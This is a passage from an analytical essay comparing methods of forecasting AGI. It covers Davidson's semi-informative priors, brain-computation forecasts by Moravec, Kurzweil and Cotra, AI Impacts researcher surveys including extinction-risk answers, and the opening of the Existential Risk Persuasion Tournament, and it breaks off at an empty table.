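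A third version defines a trial as a 1% increase in the most computing power anyone has used to train a single system. This requires an exchange rate between research and computing power. OpenAI found that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a standard image-recognition test by a factor of 44 in seven years (about 5.5 halvings). Total research effort roughly doubled over the same period, so Davidson treated one doubling of research as worth about five doublings of computing power.

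The answer then depends on how much computing power companies will buy. Davidson assumed that the price of computing would fall a hundredfold by 2036 and that the most expensive training run would cost either $100 million or $100 billion. With the central settings, the estimate is 7% for the lower spending figure and 13% for the higher. The lower figure is already out of date, since Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train. Davidson's central estimate in this version is 15%, because he also gave weight to calculations based on the brain and on evolution.

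The published estimates for AGI by 2036 are:

| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, counting only from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more research effort | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

To combine the different kinds of trial, Davidson gave each a starting weight of 30%, left 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible, and then shifted weight towards the assumptions under which 64 years without AGI were more likely. This gave an 8% probability of AGI by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%, and a 20% probability by 2100.

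The reweighting can change a forecast a great deal. Suppose someone starts with a 20% chance that AGI is impossible and, if it is possible, a 1 in 10 chance that it arrives in the first year. By 2020, this person should be 67% sure that AGI is impossible. Someone who started with a first-year chance of 1 in 300 should be only 23% sure. Davidson finds the jump to 67% implausible and takes it as a reason not to start with a first-year chance as high as 1 in 10.

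Davidson's median date, after 2100, was late even for the organisation that published it. A participant in the discussion *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* recalled that another of its reports had a median of about 30 years, and that Davidson's implied a significantly longer wait.

### The start date and the idea of a trial

The choice of 1956 is debatable because people have tried to automate their work for thousands of years. Counting every year since 5000 BC equally would reduce the estimated chance of AGI by 2036 to about 0.2%, whatever the value of *N*. But very little technological progress happened in most of those years. When Davidson weighted them by population, economic growth or technological progress, the years before 1956 were equivalent to 139 to 220 modern years. This lowers the estimate for *N* = 300 from 4.2% to about 3%.

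One could also start in 2000, when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable, on the grounds that earlier attempts had no real chance. That raises the estimate only to 4.8% for *N* = 300, but from 12% to 19% for *N* = 50. Discounting the early failures raises the estimate most for people who thought AGI would be easy.

Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains that Davidson's model treats AGI research as repeated attempts with the same unknown chance of success, like tosses of one biased coin. A LessWrong commenter on the piece raised a deeper objection: AGI has no clear-cut "first trial", let alone one with a sensible probability that tells us anything about later trials. The commenter called the prior useless.

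Part of this objection can be answered, because the length of a trial makes no real difference if the starting chance changes with it. A median wait of 299 years is 3,588 months, so *N* becomes 3,589 when each trial is a month. With 768 failed months by the end of 2020 and 192 more until the end of 2036, the chance of AGI by then is 192/4,548, or 4.2% again. But it does matter whether trials are defined by years, research effort or computing power, as the published estimates show.

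The assumption of a constant chance of success is harder to defend, because too many steps were missing in 1957 for anyone to have built AGI then. Davidson discusses this most fully in his reply to the philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser. He tried a model in which AGI requires several independent achievements. With the chance of success in the first century held fixed, the estimate for 2036 rises from 4.2% with one achievement to 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred, because the model moves probability from the early years, when AGI was out of reach, to later ones.

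However, that result assumes we have no idea how many achievements are left. If we knew that three independent ones were missing and applied Laplace's rule to each, the chance of completing all three by 2036 would be 0.2³, or 0.8%, compared with 20% for one. What remains to be done can therefore matter much more than the number of years that have passed, but the person in isolation knows nothing about it.

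### A single number

The economist Robin Hanson's *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) opens with a complaint about mathematical papers that make readers dig for key assumptions scattered through the text. Another academic reviewer thought Davidson's report was the most serious attempt at the question so far but would not have bet money on the result. This reviewer wanted to keep a set of weighted probability distributions, because averaging them hides how unsure we are.

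Davidson accepted that this could change a decision and gave an example. Suppose investing in safety research is worth 3 if AGI is near and 0 if it is far away, while not investing is worth 1 either way. Suppose also that AGI is near on one of five equally weighted views. Investing is then worth 0.6 on average, less than the 1 from not investing, so someone who maximises expected value does not invest. But the greatest possible regret is 1 from investing and 2 from not investing, so a cautious person who wants to limit their worst regret invests.

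The method also has no track record. Davidson suggested testing it by listing technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important and checking whether it would have given well-calibrated forecasts of them, but he left that for future work.

### The progress it leaves out

The model excludes all evidence about how close AI is to AGI and how quickly it is improving. Davidson lists this as a weakness and grants that some people consider this evidence the most important. In 2021 the omission made the near-term estimates too high, because AI systems at the time were clearly not about to become AGI. A simple correction was to assume that nobody would build AGI by 2025, which lowered the central estimate for 2036 from 8% to 4.6%. Nobody did, so the central settings now give roughly 4.6%.

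The estimate is probably too low now because it leaves out progress. GPT-5 scored more than twice as high as GPT-4 on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale for AGI. The model counts the years between the two systems only as more failures, each of which lowers the yearly chance of success, though most people who saw those scores would have raised their estimate.

Davidson meant the result as a starting point to combine with other evidence. A probability of 4.6% is odds of about 1 to 21. If someone thinks recent progress is ten times as likely in a world that gets AGI by 2036 as in one that does not, the odds become 10 to 21, a probability of about 32%. Someone who thinks it is only three times as likely gets about 13%. To argue about who is right, they would have to discuss what current systems can do and what is still missing.

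## Forecasts from the computing power of the brain

Davidson's imaginary forecaster has no idea how far AI is from human ability. Other forecasters have tried to measure that distance in computing power. The brain proves that general intelligence is possible, so they estimated how much computation it does and extended the trend in computer hardware to find the year when computers would match it. Hans Moravec published a forecast of this kind in 1988, the inventor Ray Kurzweil in 1999 and 2005, and Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy in 2020.

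### Moravec and Kurzweil

Moravec extrapolated from the retina, whose computations scientists understood better than those of any other part of the brain, to estimate that the whole brain performs about 10¹³ (10 trillion) operations per second. In *Mind Children* (1988), he predicted that supercomputers would reach this speed by about 2010 and that human-level AI would arrive around then. Supercomputers reached it in 2008, according to Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). The hardware forecast, made two decades earlier, was off by only two years, but no machine had matched human intelligence by 2010.

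Moravec estimated the computing power needed to run a mind but not the computation needed to train one. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train and was nowhere near human level. A machine doing 10¹³ operations per second would need more than 300 years to train it. Yudkowsky, a MIRI researcher, thinks Moravec could hardly have known in 1988 how much computation training would require. At the time, programmers wrote a chess program, perhaps adjusted a few values, and ran it, and enormous training runs were still decades away.

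Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, 2,000 times Moravec's figure. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) predicted that a computer costing $4,000 in 1999 dollars would match this by 2019. *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* (2019) compared the prediction with an Apple iMac Pro that cost over $10,000 and performed about 11 trillion operations per second, about 1/1,800 of Kurzweil's figure. Closing that gap takes about 11 doublings, so the prediction was 11 years early if computing power per dollar doubles every year, or 27 years early if it doubles every two and a half years, the rate Cotra later used.

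The rest of the book's predictions have a mixed record. Kurzweil marked 89 of 108 predictions for 2009 as "entirely correct", according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, which calls scoring them difficult and contentious. *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020) reports that outside assessors judged about half of the 2009 predictions right and half wrong, and more than half of the 2019 predictions strongly wrong. Getting about half right is fairly good for detailed predictions made ten years ahead, but Kurzweil's own count is a poor guide to how far to trust his later predictions.

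In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil expected machines to reach human-level intelligence by 2029. He may still turn out to be roughly right, though his forecast for cheap hardware was far too early. Moravec was right about the hardware but expected human-level AI far too early. The year when a computer matches the brain's speed has evidently been a poor guide to the year when AI matches people.

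### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra's report estimates when a project could afford enough computing power to train "transformative AI", meaning a system that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did if people ran many copies of it. Transformative AI is defined by its effects, so it is not quite the same as AGI. Announcing the report in *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra warned that the numbers were "very much in flux".

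The first step was to estimate how many operations the training would take with the algorithms of 2020. Nobody knew, so Cotra used six comparisons with biology, or "anchors". Epoch AI gives their medians and the weight that Cotra put on each:

| Anchor | What it assumes | Operations needed | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes about as much computation as a brain does from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
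| Neural network, short horizon | A network about as powerful as the brain, with feedback after seconds or minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | The same power, with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
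| Evolution | Training repeats all the computation in nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six anchors are far too low. For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time and that the average one computed about as much as a nematode worm.

The "horizon" is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the system has made it better or worse. This is almost none for predicting the next word, but might be months for planning a research project. Cotra considered the horizon the largest source of uncertainty. For the other main quantities, Yudkowsky quotes about 10¹⁶ operations per second for the network and 10¹³ training updates. If each update covers 30,000 seconds of experience, near the middle of the medium range, training takes 3 × 10³³ operations. Cotra's median for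 that anchor is ten times higher, after adjustments for evidence from machine learning.

Cotra then estimated when someone could afford this much computation. She assumed that the largest training run would cost $1 billion in 2025 and that spending would then double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's GDP. She also assumed that the price of an operation would halve every two and a half years until it had fallen by a factor of a million, and that better algorithms would halve the operations needed for a given result every two to three years.

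These trends combine into effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency. If a new algorithm reaches the same ability with a third of the operations, each operation counts as three. If the largest training run in 2025 cost $1 billion, at 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar, it would use 4 × 10²⁶ operations. By 2040 a dollar would buy 64 times as many operations, and the budget would be about 180 times as large. If algorithms became twice as efficient every two and a half years from 2020, they would multiply effective compute by another 256. Effective compute in 2040 would then be about 10³³, enough for the genome anchor but not for the medium-horizon network.

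Combining all the anchors gave about an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

### "The trick that never works"

In his essay, Yudkowsky argues against the whole method on the basis of its track record. Most of the essay is imagined conversations, first with Moravec, then with an anonymous person who counted the computations of evolution, and finally with Open Philanthropy. Each newcomer has corrected the previous forecaster's mistake and believes that the method now works. The essay also recounts a real exchange with Kurzweil at a talk in about 2004.

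Yudkowsky also explains why he expects the method to keep failing. The date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building AI, and how much computing power AGI takes at that level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph only the first, so they use the brain to fill in the rest. Yudkowsky compares this to forecasting AGI from the brain's energy use. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that AGI will arrive once we can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and computers use energy so differently. He argues that they use computation just as differently.

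Yudkowsky also cited Platt's law, a half-joking rule that forecasts always put human-level AI 30 years away, as Cotra's did. He suspected that the assumed rate of algorithmic progress was adjustable enough to produce that answer. If the same rate had held in earlier years, people using the methods of 2006 could have matched any AI of 2021 with about fifty times the computing power. Yudkowsky found this absurd, since networks with many layers barely worked in 2006. He came closer here than in the essay's other objections to identifying the input that failed.

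In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy answers that the report was meant to give a likely latest date for transformative AI. He argues that if people can afford one very expensive way to build it, someone will probably build it that way or more cheaply, so a new method would only bring the date forward. Yudkowsky had doubted that the expensive way would work, and guessed that a scaled-up GPT would level off at around GPT-4. Later models are much more capable than GPT-4, but their developers used new training methods as well as scaling.

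This defence reads the report as a rough upper limit on when AI will arrive, which is compatible with AI arriving much earlier than 2050. But in passages that Karnofsky quotes, Cotra treats the result as "a rough central estimate" and expects the model to give too high a probability in the very short term. Anyone who relied on the report's 8% probability for 2030 was also not using it as an upper limit.

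Karnofsky also disputes the track record. He doubts that past forecasts fit Platt's law closely, and notes that people who had read the report had median forecasts ranging from under 15 years to his own 40. He finds Moravec's forecast, which he gives as 2010 to 2020, impressive for one made decades ahead about a technology with no roadmap. Most people in 1988 would have said that human-level AI was very far off, and if it arrives by the 2030s, Moravec will have been closer to the right date than they were.

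Three forecasts are a small sample, and their errors do not all point the same way. Moravec's date was too early, Kurzweil's is unresolved, and Cotra's now looks too late. This is a reason to put wide margins around any date from this method, but not to move the date earlier or later. Yudkowsky accepts in the essay that if the anchors provide almost no information, they also cannot be evidence that 2050 is too late, so he bases that claim on his own view of AI instead. His own record includes a prediction from 1999, when he was a teenager, that self-improving AI would surpass humanity in about 2020.

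### The wrong input

It is too early to score Cotra's median of 2052, but we now have several years of data on the inputs. Crox (2025), in *Takeoff speeds update*, used estimates from Epoch AI to revise Davidson's 2023 model, which built on Cotra's report and added the effect of AI speeding up AI research. Scott Alexander (2026), in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, used Crox's comparison to find out what had gone wrong with Cotra's forecast.

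Cotra forecast spending and chip prices well, and so more or less predicted the boom in data centres. Her main error was underestimating algorithmic progress, which she put at about 30% a year. Epoch AI estimates it at about 200%, meaning that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. She also did not account for training runs getting longer, which made a smaller difference. Effective compute therefore grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold.

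A simplified calculation shows how much each error matters. Suppose AGI needs 10¹² times the effective compute of GPT-3, roughly the distance that Alexander describes, and that growth has been constant since 2020:

| Inputs | Growth per year | Years needed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both as forecast | 3.6× | 22 | 2042 |
| Observed computing power, forecast algorithms | 4.7× | 18 | 2038 |
| Forecast computing power, observed algorithms | 8.3× | 13 | 2033 |
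| Both as observed | 10.7× | 12 | 2032 |

Correcting the assumed rate of algorithmic improvement alone removes more than eight of the ten years of error. Cotra's actual median was ten years later than the date in the first row because she expected spending to grow more slowly after 2025 and eventually reach its limit. If algorithms improved threefold each year, AI would make most of the necessary progress before that slowdown had much effect, so one wrong growth rate could move the date by about two decades.

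Cotra had relied mainly on the OpenAI study of image recognition that Davidson also used. The study found that the computation needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months, or progress of about 68% a year. She assumed a slower halving time of two to three years, reasoning that researchers could improve directly on a narrow test but not on a transformative system that did not exist. She wrote that she had "spent the least time thinking about" this component. Later research found that measured progress varies about tenfold with the difficulty of the task, and the image test was an easy one.

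Crox made two changes to Davidson's model, which together moved full automation of the economy from 2040 to about 2030. Faster growth rates based on Epoch AI's numbers moved it only to late 2034, although Alexander says that putting those numbers into the model moves AGI to 2030. The other change was Crox's judgement that AI systems from late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, which lowered the computation needed for full automation from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² operations. Crox calls this the more debatable change and credits the growth rates with about half of the shift. The estimate of how much computation AGI needs therefore affected the model's forecast about as much as the speed of progress did.

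The 200% figure is uncertain. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* argues for a far higher rate. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* questions whether efficiency has grown exponentially at all, because many optimisations have a ceiling and some of the most important changes, such as training on human feedback, are hard to express as savings in computation.

### Judging the date or the parts

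Alexander considers the report a partial success because, with one or two numbers corrected, its forecast would have seemed remarkably good six years later. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that a forecast should be judged by whether it was right, and that Yudkowsky, who expected an earlier date, did much better than Cotra.

Forecasters can compare the inputs with data decades before the headline date arrives, and an error in one input shows which part to fix. If Cotra's median date proved too late, that alone would not show whether she had misjudged the brain, the chips or the algorithms.

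However, the parts of a forecast that are easiest to check may not be the ones that determine its conclusion. Moravec's hardware forecast was excellent, but it did not help him predict AI because he was wrong about how hardware would lead to intelligence. Cotra's model links the two by estimating how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, and nobody can test that estimate directly until someone builds it. Alexander thinks the anchors fit how far AI has come and how far it still seems to have to go, but his impression is much weaker evidence than the data on spending.

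One reason to doubt that estimate is that it relied on a guess that machines were about 300 times less efficient than the brain. David Schneider-Joseph, whose comment Alexander repeats in *Open Thread 422*, points out that the guess drew on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. These comparisons would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later, so they are weak evidence about the algorithms of 2020 in particular. Even at Cotra's slow rate, 20 years of algorithmic progress changes the computation needed by a factor of about 250.

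Averaging the anchors does not remove this problem. Alexander observes that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel, so keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the result. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence* compares this to an economist who predicts 2.5% growth after averaging in the second coming of Christ and the arrival of helpful aliens. Even if the extremes cancel, a prime minister who saw them would stop trusting the rest of the forecast.

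The same piece argues that Yudkowsky was right about new methods too. Since 2024, developers have improved AI partly by letting models compute for longer before they answer. By one estimate, GPT-5 took little more than twice as much computation to train as GPT-4, while each earlier generation took about a hundred times as much as the one before. Alexander sees this as a change in the trend, but too small to count as the paradigm shift that Yudkowsky predicted. Either way, ability rose without a matching increase in training computation, the quantity Cotra was tracking.

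Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, criticised Cotra's model for using single fixed values for the halving times of prices and algorithms. Entering a range for each would have treated uncertainty better and given more weight to early dates. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?* compared Cotra's inputs with those of superforecasters and found that the price of computing accounted for much of the difference in their results.

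Correcting one input afterwards also assumes that Cotra would have kept the others the same. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suspects that social pressure at Open Philanthropy favoured a later date. If so, a higher estimate of algorithmic progress might have led her to choose anchors that required more computing power, keeping the forecast at about 2050. The commenter admits that this is very hard to disprove. Cotra did adjust her estimate of algorithmic progress in a way that made the forecast later, but she published her reasons and expected many readers to want a different number.

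## Surveys of AI researchers from 2016 to 2024

Published predictions come from people who chose to make them. A survey partly avoids this selection bias by putting the same questions to everyone on a list. AI Impacts has run its Expert Survey on Progress in AI four times, most recently in December 2024. It published the results of that round in September 2026 in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

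The first two rounds went to people who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. The last two also included people who had published at three other conferences or in a journal. The table gives the years by which the combined forecast reaches a 50% probability, first for HLMI, which covers every task, and then for the "full automation of labour", when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

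| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | HLMI | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

For the 2024 round, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies, according to Portfolio, then removed people it had invited by mistake. The low response rate matters if the people who replied think differently from those who didn't. A reader of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) objected that researchers unconcerned about AI risk may never have opened the survey. The sample probably also has too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues the survey drew from. These people see new systems first, so including more of them might have made the forecast dates earlier.

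The HLMI date hardly moved between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, even though GPT-3 came out in that period, but it moved more than a decade earlier over the next year, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. Forecasts for specific tasks changed much less. Grace and colleagues found that the expected dates for the 32 tasks included in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys moved only one year earlier on average, with 21 tasks moving earlier and 11 later. The HLMI and task dates would probably have moved more closely together if respondents had worked out the HLMI date from the tasks that lead up to it.

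### From three answers to one curve

Each respondent to the survey gives three pairs of a year and a probability rather than a full forecast. Half of them estimate how many years it will take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, and the other half estimate the probability for fixed periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years.

The two versions of the question produce very different answers, even though they seem equivalent. In 2023, the median respondent who was given fixed probabilities and asked for years put a 50% chance of HLMI within 20 years. The median respondent who was given fixed periods and asked for probabilities put the chance at 30% within 20 years and 50% within 40. Grace and colleagues do not know which version is more accurate, so they weight them equally. The 2047 date is therefore a compromise between two groups whose combined forecasts were 17 and 34 years away.

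To combine the answers, they fit a smooth curve called a gamma distribution to each person's three points. They then average the heights of the curves in each year, and the 50% date is the year when this average reaches 50%.

*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalysed the 2023 data and found problems at both steps. A gamma distribution has only two adjustable numbers, so it can match two of a person's points exactly but usually not the third. One respondent thought an event was 90% likely within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Curves that pass through all three points fix this, though they barely change the combined result.

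The averaging method matters more. Suppose three people give HLMI a 2%, 10% and 90% chance by 2045. The mean is 34%, mostly because of one person, while the median is 10%. For later years the effect reverses, because a minority still give very low probabilities, which lowers the mean. On the occupations question, the mean does not reach 80% until 2843.

Adamczewski used the median, and also merged the questions about tasks and occupations into one forecast:

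| Method | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original analysis, tasks only | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Adamczewski, tasks and occupations | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

So the same survey can support "a 50% chance by 2047" or "a 20% chance by 2048". Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median is better than the mean, and only moderate confidence in merging the questions. He is much more confident that any summary should show how far respondents disagree. On his analysis, a quarter of them gave full automation less than a 1% chance by 2048 and another quarter gave it more than 60%, so a single date in the middle describes neither group.

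### Why jobs take longer than tasks

The last two columns of the first table have never been less than 56 years apart. This is hard to explain, since machines that can do every task can presumably do every job. Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, originally meant "task" to include whole occupations. On that reading, HLMI should arrive no earlier than full automation. The survey assigned the questions at random, so differences between the two groups of respondents are unlikely to explain the gap.

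Grace and colleagues suggest several explanations without settling on one. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so people answering the question about full automation may have allowed for wars or other disasters. But this can hardly explain most of the gap. When asked about fixed periods, the median respondent gave HLMI a 50% chance within 40 years and full automation only a 10% chance within 50 years. For possible disruption to explain both answers, a respondent would have to think it had at least an 80% chance of preventing full automation within those 50 years.

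Respondents may also have misread one of the questions. Some may have left physical work out of "tasks" but included it in "occupations", or taken full automation to mean that employers had replaced their workers. The survey told them to consider feasibility, not adoption, but that is easy to forget when picturing a world without jobs.

The order of the questions seems a more promising explanation. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. The people asked about HLMI did neither, and may have thought mainly of tasks that AI was already learning to do. HLMI requires machines to do even the hardest task, so thinking about difficult cases first could make the answer more accurate. It could also just make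 automation feel remote. Giving both groups the same preliminary questions would show how much of the gap those questions explain.

Until someone explains the gap between the dates, quoting only one of them as what researchers expect is misleading. Adamczewski found that the earlier HLMI date had been reported far more widely.

### Milestones that have come due

HLMI itself cannot be scored yet, except for the people who expected it very soon. Some respondents in 2016 predicted it by 2024 and were wrong. The tasks are more useful, because some of them have now been done. AI Impacts counts a task as feasible when one of the best-resourced labs could build a system to do it within a year. This sample of the forecasts includes errors in both directions:

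| Task | Survey | 50% date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well as a clothing-shop employee | 2016 | About 2022 | Forecast too early |
| Write a good high-school essay | 2016 | 2026 | Chatbots could do it by 2023 |
| Code a payment-processing site from scratch | 2023 | By 2028 | Probably feasible by 2026 |
| Install the electrical wiring in a new home | 2023 | 2040 | Still open |
| Prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish | 2023 | 2045 | Feasible by 2026 |
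| Solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | 2023 | 2050 | Done in September 2026 |

The laundry forecast was too early, the error people usually expect of AI researchers. In 2023 respondents still expected robots to manage laundry within the next ten years. The essay forecast was a few years too late, a modest error for a prediction made a decade ahead. The forecasts about mathematics were wrong by about twenty years or more.

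In the December 2024 survey, the median forecast for when AI would solve a problem of Millennium Prize rank was about 2054, according to Todd. An OpenAI system solved one of the prize problems 21 months later, on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. By October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude. The volunteers who maintain Lean, a language in which computers check proofs, certified it the next day. Alpöge guided much of the approach, so it is debatable whether the AI can take sole credit for that proof, but the forecast was about 28 years too late either way.

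The survey did not ask for the chance of a solution by 2026, but a rough calculation suggests how unlikely it seemed. If someone expects a median wait of 30 years and thinks success is equally likely each year until it happens, the chance of success within 21 months is 1 − 0.5^(1.75/30), or about 4%. That forecast has a Brier score of 0.92, close to the worst possible score of 1. People who expected a solution much sooner than the median would have scored better.

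Few people outside the survey predicted this progress either. Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one who did so in July 2025. Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of AI forecasts, called the prediction "pure fantasy". Todd himself wrongly expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers, which AI was already learning to do, and having new ideas. Many of the survey's respondents may have made the same assumption.

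The 2024 answers also fit together oddly. Since 2023, the date for a Millennium-type problem had moved four years later, while the date for HLMI had moved five years earlier. Respondents as a group expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2042, but not to solve one of these problems until 2054. The two forecasts do not strictly contradict each other, because human mathematicians had not solved the remaining prize problems either, and a machine could be better than all of them and still fail. But it would be surprising if machines that surpassed every mathematician, and cost less, needed another 12 years.

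HLMI requires AI to do every task, so the slowest task determines when it arrives. Early success in mathematics therefore does not imply that HLMI will also come decades earlier than the survey's forecast. If AI cannot wire a house until 2040, success in mathematics will not bring HLMI forward unless the same AI systems also speed up robotics.

The mathematics results do undermine one assumption behind the later dates. In 2023, when respondents named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated, the largest group of answers was in computing and mathematics (91), followed by the sciences (77). Many of these people were presumably thinking of their own work. Proving theorems is only part of a mathematician's job, and a smaller part of a programmer's, but the results are a good reason for those respondents to reconsider which jobs will be last.

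### The answers on extinction

The surveys also asked for the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI, which need not mean extinction. The general version of the question has no time limit. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the answers of 1,321 researchers in 2023 had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, with the middle 90% ranging from 0% to 70%. In 2024 the median rose to 10% and the mean to 18.3%.

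The median doubled, which makes the change look larger than it was. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when a fairly small group changes its mind. In 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. In 2024, with three versions of the question combined, 51% did. The modest rise in the mean probably better reflects how much opinion shifted.

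Rewording the question affected these answers less than it affected the dates. Some respondents were asked only about the next 100 years, for example, and everyone separately gave a probability for "extremely bad" outcomes of advanced AI. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods reports that in 2023 three of the four versions had a median of 5% and the other had a median of 10%. This is good evidence that the median does not depend on one peculiar phrase, but it does not show that the respondents are right.

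AI researchers disagree with one another about the risk of extinction. In 2024 a quarter of them put it at 1% or less and another quarter at 25% or more. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, argues that outsiders can usually trust a consensus of experts, but that none exists here. Superforecasters and experts in the field also differ by roughly a factor of ten on this kind of risk. Even so, the survey shows that worry about extinction is common among people who publish AI research, though it may not be their main worry. In a different survey, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their primary concern when they could answer in their own words.

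Kauk put the survey's question to 241 language models, and their median answer was also 10%. This should not count as independent support for the survey's figure, because the models probably learned the number from published polls and other human writing. Surveys, experts or forecasters were mentioned in 18% of their explanations.

The milestone results are relevant to only one part of the extinction question: whether someone will build a sufficiently powerful AI system. That system would also have to lead to extinction. Suppose a researcher thought powerful AI had a 50% chance of eventually arriving and a 10% chance of leading to extinction if it did, for an overall risk of 5%. If the results in mathematics persuade this researcher that powerful AI is certain to arrive, the overall risk rises to 10%. If the researcher had already thought its arrival was 90% likely, the overall risk would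 rise only from 9% to 10%.

Faster progress might also raise the second probability, because it leaves less time to solve the safety problems. The size of any increase depends on how hard those problems are and how companies and governments respond, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis provides very little evidence about either.

One could check whether the respondents who forecast the milestones best gave higher or lower estimates of extinction risk. The 2023 data are public, but each person answered questions about only four of the 39 tasks, many of which AI has not done yet. Even if a clear pattern emerged, skill at predicting what AI can do might not carry over to predicting whether people will keep control of it.

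## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which the same people forecast AI milestones due within a few years and the chance of human extinction by 2100. The institute could later check whether the better short-range forecasters were more or less worried about extinction. It also wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade each other.

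### How the tournament worked

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants: 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, most of them specialists in AI, nuclear war, biological threats or climate change. Some accounts swap the two numbers, including a summary of the AI results that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute. But that summary's table lists 88 superforecasters, so there must have been more than 80.

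About 500 people applied as experts, and the institute chose among them based on publications and work history. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, calls the group a convenience sample in an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Some of the most worried experts may have been too busy to take part, and three superforecasters declined because they thought the risks were not real. About 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about extinction.

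The tournament had 59 questions. Every participant forecast the main risks for 2030, 2050 and 2100, plus a random selection of 45 shorter-range questions. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the task, according to Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023).

Participants first forecast alone, then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. In the third stage, the organisers merged the two kinds of team, and in the fourth, each team saw the other teams' forecasts. Participants could revise their forecasts at every stage and had to explain them in writing.

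The institute set money aside for bonuses on the short-range questions in 2024 and 2030. Its scoring rule, like the Brier score, rewarded people for stating what they believed. To reward persuasion, it paid cash prizes to people whose teammates voted their comments and explanations the most useful.

A bonus due in 2100 would not motivate forecasters to work harder today. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had already argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary tournaments suit this subject badly because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly. For the long-range questions, the organisers therefore used "reciprocal scoring", in which people also predict what the superforecasters and the experts will answer and earn more for closer predictions.

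The institute had tested this method on 1,500 members of the public, using short-range questions. Those who tried to match superforecasters' answers were about as accurate as those paid for accuracy, and both groups did better than people with no incentive. No one knows whether the method works for questions about 2100. The tournament's main published estimates are its participants' own beliefs, for which they received no direct reward.

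### The estimates

The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000. Neither definition covers a permanent loss of control in which few people die. The extinction definition is therefore narrower than the existential catastrophe in the AI Impacts surveys, but the tournament's "catastrophe" also includes disasters from which humanity would recover. Hadshar gives these medians for AI:

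| Outcome caused by AI | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
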